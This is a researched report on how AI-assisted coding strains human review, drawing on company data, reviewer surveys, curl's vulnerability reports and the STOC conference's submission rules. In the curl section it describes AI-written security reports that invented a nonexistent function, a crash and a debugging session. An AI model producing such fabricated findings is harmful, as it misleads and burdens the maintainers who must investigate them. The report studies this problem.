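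In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began to use AI, and attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to adopting and using the tools. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so they can't tell how much of it came from AI.

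The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
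| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, roughly nine times as many got no human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. It looks as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of close attention to give and dealt with everything else quickly. Some silent approvals were surely justified, because a simple change may need no comment. Others may have been habitual, like many approvals of permission prompts, but the two can't be told apart from the records.

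Pull requests labeled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of review, which suggests that the extra time was spent waiting rather than on revisions. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

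Thinner review didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures wouldn't detect a security hole or code that becomes hard to maintain, and He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't fall suddenly.

They consider the company close to a best case for AI because it had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. Developers' output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones it rose by 12%, which was not statistically significant. The target may also have affected review, since an engineer whose boss counts merged pull requests has less reason to hold up a colleague's. Engineers at most of Chen and Stratton's firms may have had no such target.

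### Agents' work in public projects

Visible human review is much rarer in public projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them and only AI reviews for 22.7%. People visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

Maintainers treat agents' work much as they treat human work. In projects for which the researchers had pull requests of both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the human ones. In all the other projects, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agents' requests. The type of project therefore seems to matter more than whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Many public projects have a single maintainer, who has no colleague to ask for a review and may have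 set the agent to work.

In the projects with pull requests from both agents and people, about 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Counting comments therefore overstates how much people evaluated the agents' code.

The records also miss some review. A maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without comment, or reject a bad one without explanation, and Duma and colleagues count both as unreviewed. Counting only accepted changes avoids the second problem but gives a similar result. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22%.

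*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks. In 332 active projects, the review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. There was no consistent gap when the results were weighted by contributor instead. Agents' work may get slightly less human review than people's work in the same project, but the evidence is weak.

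Firms and public projects differ partly because firms usually have someone whose job includes reviewing a colleague's code. The difference between Chen and Stratton's firms and the company with the target is harder to explain, and may be smaller than it looks. At that company, the average number of human comments per pull request also rose after the announcement, although the share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell by almost half. A few changes with long discussions can raise the average while many others get no comments. The 38.6% increase in comments at Chen and Stratton's firms could also have come with a fall in the share of changes that got any, and data on how many changes got no comments would settle this.

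### Other explanations for the gap

A Jellyfish post about an early version of Chen and Stratton's study listed reasons besides review why faster coding might not produce more features. Teams may be waiting for requirements, design decisions or testing. Engineers may spend the time they save on better tests and old problems. Companies may use AI mainly for low-risk maintenance, or it may be too early to see the results.

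The last of these has some support, because Chen and Stratton's estimate of finished work rose between August and November, and the company with the target needed ten months to reach it. The idea that AI goes mostly into maintenance has less support. At that company, bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level and new features to 2.1 times, while maintenance grew only as fast as pull requests overall, to 1.8 times. But the researchers sorted changes partly by their titles, which AI tools often write, and results from one company may not hold at others.

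Product decisions and testing are harder to rule out. An article from the publisher O'Reilly argues that product decisions, design reviews, quality checks, compliance and release procedures held up releases, and that coding never did. It cites data on 28 million runs from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic tests. Activity was high on the separate copies of the code where developers prepare changes, but flat or falling on the main copy. A change has to pass both automatic tests and human review to reach the main copy, so either could explain the difference. An engineering director at Anthropic said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as her team's bottlenecks.

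Review probably accounts for part of the gap, since reviews took 56% longer and labor shifted toward them. Slow product decisions alone would cause engineers to run out of approved tasks, but they would not obviously make reviews longer. The evidence doesn't show how much of the gap is due to review. A firm could find out by giving extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams and seeing whether those teams finish more work, but none of these studies included such an experiment.

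Weak demand probably explains little of the gap between pull requests and releases, since developers can release software that nobody uses, though it may matter more after release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found that the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, sharply in some. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share failed to attract even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones, and faster code review would do little about either problem. These marketplaces leave out the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other companies. With that software, a customer has often asked for a feature before anyone builds it.

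## Surveys of reviewers and cases of overloaded institutions

Company records show that reviews take longer after a firm adopts agents, but not what reviewers find difficult or how tired they feel. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at a large multinational software company about code review. The paper doesn't name the company, though all four researchers worked at Microsoft.

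The study began with interviews of 24 developers, most of them with very heavy review loads. A survey then went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on a colleague's code, and about 9% of those invited gave usable responses, 2,590 in all. The typical respondent spends 6 to 10 hours a week on review. People who are struggling may have been keener to answer, which would make the problems look more common than they are.

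### What makes AI-assisted changes harder to review

Keeping up with reviews has become harder since AI-assisted coding began, according to 56% of the respondents who could compare. Another 22% said it had become easier. The survey also asked about specific problems:

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
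| The reviewer feels pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review is less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacks needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code is subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author can't explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Descriptions of code changes have improved, but authors are less able to explain the changes. An AI can write a full description for an author who never read the code, which probably explains both answers. A reviewer who asks such an author why the code works a certain way learns nothing and has to work it out alone. One interviewee had tried to coach an author's AI through review comments, while the author only relayed messages.

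Reviewers also can no longer judge from a colleague's name how closely anyone has looked at the code. They used to read a careful colleague's code more quickly than a beginner's, but one interviewee now gives every change the scrutiny he would give an intern's.

Subtle errors are hard to find because the code often does what the author asked. In one case, an AI-assisted change fixed a problem in an email product but broke the way people normally view their mail. The team noticed only after the change was merged into the shared code.

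Reviewers also have more to decide. 71% of respondents said their reviews have shifted toward larger questions such as design and intent, and 44% said authors now discuss the design with them less in advance (20% disagreed). A reviewer may therefore first see a bad design when thousands of lines of code already depend on it.

The burden of review seems uneven. Interviewees complained that authors and their agents kept repeating mistakes and wasted reviewers' time, but survey respondents said both problems had become less common. Newman and colleagues chose interviewees who do a lot of reviewing, and some of them work on old code that AI handles badly. A company could have a serious review problem among a few dozen key people while its average reviewer copes fairly well.

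### Feeling tired and missing errors

Of the respondents, 56% said code review is more mentally draining than it was before AI, and 24% disagreed. 53% said they had less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed. Many reviewers feel worse, but these answers don't show that they catch fewer faults, since a tired reviewer can compensate by reading more slowly.

The answers also rely on people's memory of how review felt before AI, and their general opinion of AI may bias that memory. Someone who now reviews for ten hours a week instead of six could feel more drained even if each change is no more tiring to review than before. Reviewing for fewer hours would help her, but a better interface might not.

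The 35% who say they often review less thoroughly than they want come closer to reporting a decline in quality. But the cause could be the size of the changes or pressure from authors, and nobody checked which faults these reviewers missed.

Anthropic's study of permission prompts has the opposite gap, because a count of refused commands can't show whether the testers felt tired. To connect tiredness with errors, a company could plant known faults in its reviewers' queues and ask them at random times how tired they are. If each reviewer's catch rate falls when they report being tired, questionnaires could serve as an easy warning sign. If not, a manager who relies on reviewers to say when they need a break will miss some of the worst reviewing.

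### Why AI review and heavy workloads go together

Most respondents (82%) had used AI to help review code. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people use or encounter AI review, and none was linked to less difficulty keeping up. Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

Reviewers with the longest queues have the most reason to try AI review, so this doesn't show that it fails. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that reviews could fill eight hours of his day. Suppose that 40% of reviewers with light workloads struggle to keep up, and that 80% of those with heavy workloads would struggle without AI. If only the second group uses AI, and it cuts their share to 60%, a survey would still find that more users than nonusers struggle, even though AI helped.

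The survey also had few people to compare users with, since only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review and 93% had seen an AI bot comment on changes they were reviewing. Someone who never uses AI personally may still benefit from the bot. If authors notice that reviews come back faster and submit more changes, the extra work could also cancel out the benefit.

Of the respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, 4% said it had made them worse, and 68% said it had made them faster. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. People can also feel better about their checking without catching more errors, as in the interface study where a new display raised confidence in wrong answers. A company could test whether AI review helps by giving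 it to randomly chosen teams and comparing their waiting times and later bugs with those of the other teams.

### Reviewers who don't know enough about the code

In a second survey, LeadDev, which publishes material for engineering managers, asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe how well reviewers understand what they approve, and 325 of them finished the questionnaire. The headline result was that 45% of respondents consider review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. That figure deserves some caution because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and gains from such a result.

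*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system.

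CodeRabbit benefits from these answers too, because they make human review look inadequate, but they fit the complaints in the larger survey about size and unexplained changes. If they are roughly right, reviewers lack knowledge of the code as well as time, and an extra hour helps little if they don't know what else depends on the code.

Few companies can notice a decline. Only 22% of respondents said their organizations track defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs track no review metrics.

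### curl: from invented flaws to real ones

curl is a free program that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that there are perhaps thirty billion installations. A small team checks reports of security flaws, and some of its members also sell support for curl. Until early 2026, the project paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities, an arrangement called a bug bounty.

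curl's bug bounty attracted AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg (2026), in the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash never happened and the debugging session was made up. A person could produce such a report in minutes and lose nothing if it failed, while the team had to investigate it. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to the Russian news article *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). The team therefore went from checking fewer than seven reports for each real vulnerability to checking more than 20. The bounty ended on February 1, 2026, according to Stenberg's slides.

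Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that fake reports to curl have practically stopped since the spring. Ending the rewards may have helped, but AI models also improved over the same months, and it's hard to separate the two effects. The volume of reports kept growing without the money, so people had other reasons to send them. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *26th May 2026*. All of the hundreds of reports in the months before October involved AI to some extent.

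Accurate reports have made the work harder. According to the slides, each report takes hours to days to assess, and better ones take longer. A reviewer can reject a fake once she finds that the function it describes doesn't exist. If the bug is real, she has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it, and Stenberg finds that AI is still bad at judging this. About ten new reports arrived each day for several days in October, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of October 24, 2026. If each took only two hours, the team would have needed about 20 hours a day to assess them.

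*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had asked to join. The curl team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Although 41 of the 45 reports pointed to a real defect, a good result by the usual measure of an AI's accuracy, the team had to read all 45 long reports to find the five vulnerabilities and the one piece of dangerous advice. Almost two weeks after the batch arrived, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing.

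curl has tried several ways to reduce the load. In July it refused all vulnerability reports for a month and asked researchers to keep their findings until August. Since October 26 it has handled reports of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. He also says it doesn't reduce the work per report, and hopes only to share it among more people.

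*Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026 reports that curl had merged code from more than 200 people so far that year, a record. Many of them use AI, and Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing their contributions. Only eight new vulnerability reports came in that week, and none was confirmed. But *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026 reports another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner, and the team put off dealing with them until after its next release.

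### STOC: twice as many papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. For 2027, its program committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in November.

The committee has 99 members. With three reviews per paper, 1,665 papers need about 5,000 reviews, or 50 per member, compared with 24 per member for 800 papers. Committee members can ask other researchers for help, but those researchers may also face more requests from other conferences.

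STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes a problem much like the one with code. AI has made it easier for an author to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or its field. Even if the paper is correct, such an author can't answer questions about it at the conference, which is partly a place for researchers to learn from each other.

The committee limited each author to five submissions. It also made names and papers public, so authors are accountable to colleagues for their work and reviewers can give the papers to an AI without breaching confidentiality. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears on screen and explains it, though AI can help with the slides.

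Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A reviewer could therefore reject some papers in a few minutes. The rule could also hurt a good researcher who is a bad speaker, although the committee says it won't judge production quality.

If a simple recording takes half a day, authors would spend about 6,700 hours making 1,665 videos. That is a lot of work to impose on people who mostly understand their papers. Perfectionists could easily spend longer. Huiberts (2026) reports in *The STOC Video* that she spent half a week on an elaborate video for the previous conference. Reviewers would need about 700 hours to watch every video once, so the rule saves them time only if they watch selectively.

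Submissions to STOC doubled despite its limit of five papers per researcher. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, but their deadlines were earlier, when AI was less capable, so the comparison doesn't show that STOC's limit failed. Most researchers probably submit far fewer than five papers to one conference, but the limit may have stopped a few people from submitting dozens, and without it the total could have been much higher.

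Authors will hear the committee's decisions on February 1, 2027, so it is too early to know how the videos affected reviewing. The committee describes the rules as experiments. STOC treats papers without a video as withdrawn. If many authors failed to send one by the November 16 deadline, that would be some evidence that the requirement deters people, but it would not show that they were the people it was meant to deter.

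### Who pays for each remedy

Reviewers have little time to spare, so most remedies move the cost to someone else:

| Remedy | Example | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on volume | Five papers per author at STOC | Authors with more good work than the limit allows |
| Authors check first | Self-review before asking a colleague | Authors |
| Proof of understanding | A video for each paper | Authors, including those who wrote without AI |
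| More paid reviewers | Extra people or hours for code review | The employer |
| Refusal | curl's month without vulnerability reports | Users, and people with valid reports |

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers chose the two remedies they considered most helpful for code review. Self-review by the author came first with 27%, followed by giving reviewers more context on the author's intent with 26%. Blocking changes that are too large and assigning more people or hours each got 11%.

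These votes measure opinion, and some seem to come from people who have not tried the remedy they chose. About 13% of respondents said their teams had tried nothing or had no significant problem, yet almost everyone who answered that question also picked favorite remedies. Reviewers may also favor self-review because someone else does the work.

Still, the reasoning behind self-review is sound, because an author knows what she wanted and can notice a misunderstanding that a colleague would miss. In the break-even example, a reviewer who also redoes the faulty work she catches completes about 12 tasks a day. If authors found and fixed half of the faults before submitting, the reviewer would complete about 14. The gain is modest because each check still takes her 20 minutes. It would be larger if authors also made the work quicker to read during self-review, for example by removing unnecessary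 code.

A rule that requires self-review can also become a formality, because an author could ask the agent to check its own code. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations already rely on agents to do this. CodeRabbit gives its own engineers a stronger incentive. Like Meta, it lets most low-risk changes through without human review, but engineers who ship risky changes without requesting review lose this freedom until their record improves. The company's CEO described the rule to Kerner but gave no results.

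Per-person limits are easy to enforce but work poorly when AI brings in new people. The curl project allows each contributor two open pull requests at a time, so its 200 contributors could have 400 open at once, and each newcomer could add two more. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, has a rule that accounts for the supply of reviewers. From 2027, an author may submit at most one paper whose authors all lack the publication record to qualify as reviewers. The burden falls on newcomers, who must find an experienced coauthor or submit only their best paper.

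Reviewers report that authors who can't explain their changes have become more common, and Stenberg suspects the same of some contributors who send him long AI-written explanations. Asking authors to show that they understand their work addresses this problem, but it doesn't establish that the work is correct, since someone can give a clear talk about a flawed proof. STOC's video is thus better suited to choosing speakers than to finding errors, and a software company that only wants working code has less use for such a test.

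Developers rated hiring more paid reviewers surprisingly low, given that it would add capacity without burdening authors. They may doubt that a newcomer can judge code she doesn't know. Skilled maintainers can also be hard to replace. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl supports, will stop working on it in April 2027, and *Daniel's week* of October 16, 2026 calls it unlikely that a skilled new team will appear by then. Paying people who already know a project to work more hours on it could help more, though volunteers might have to give up another job. Neither curl nor STOC has tested this.

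Refusing submissions saves time immediately, but at curl the relief was temporary. Researchers had saved their findings for August, and by October the team was again close to its capacity. curl also can't refuse real vulnerabilities for good. If it declines to give one an official identifier, the finder can appeal and get the identifier from someone else, and some of curl's developers have customers who pay for secure releases. Ignoring a real flaw also harms users who never knew about the report. STOC can refuse submissions more easily, because a rejected paper stays public and its author can submit it elsewhere.
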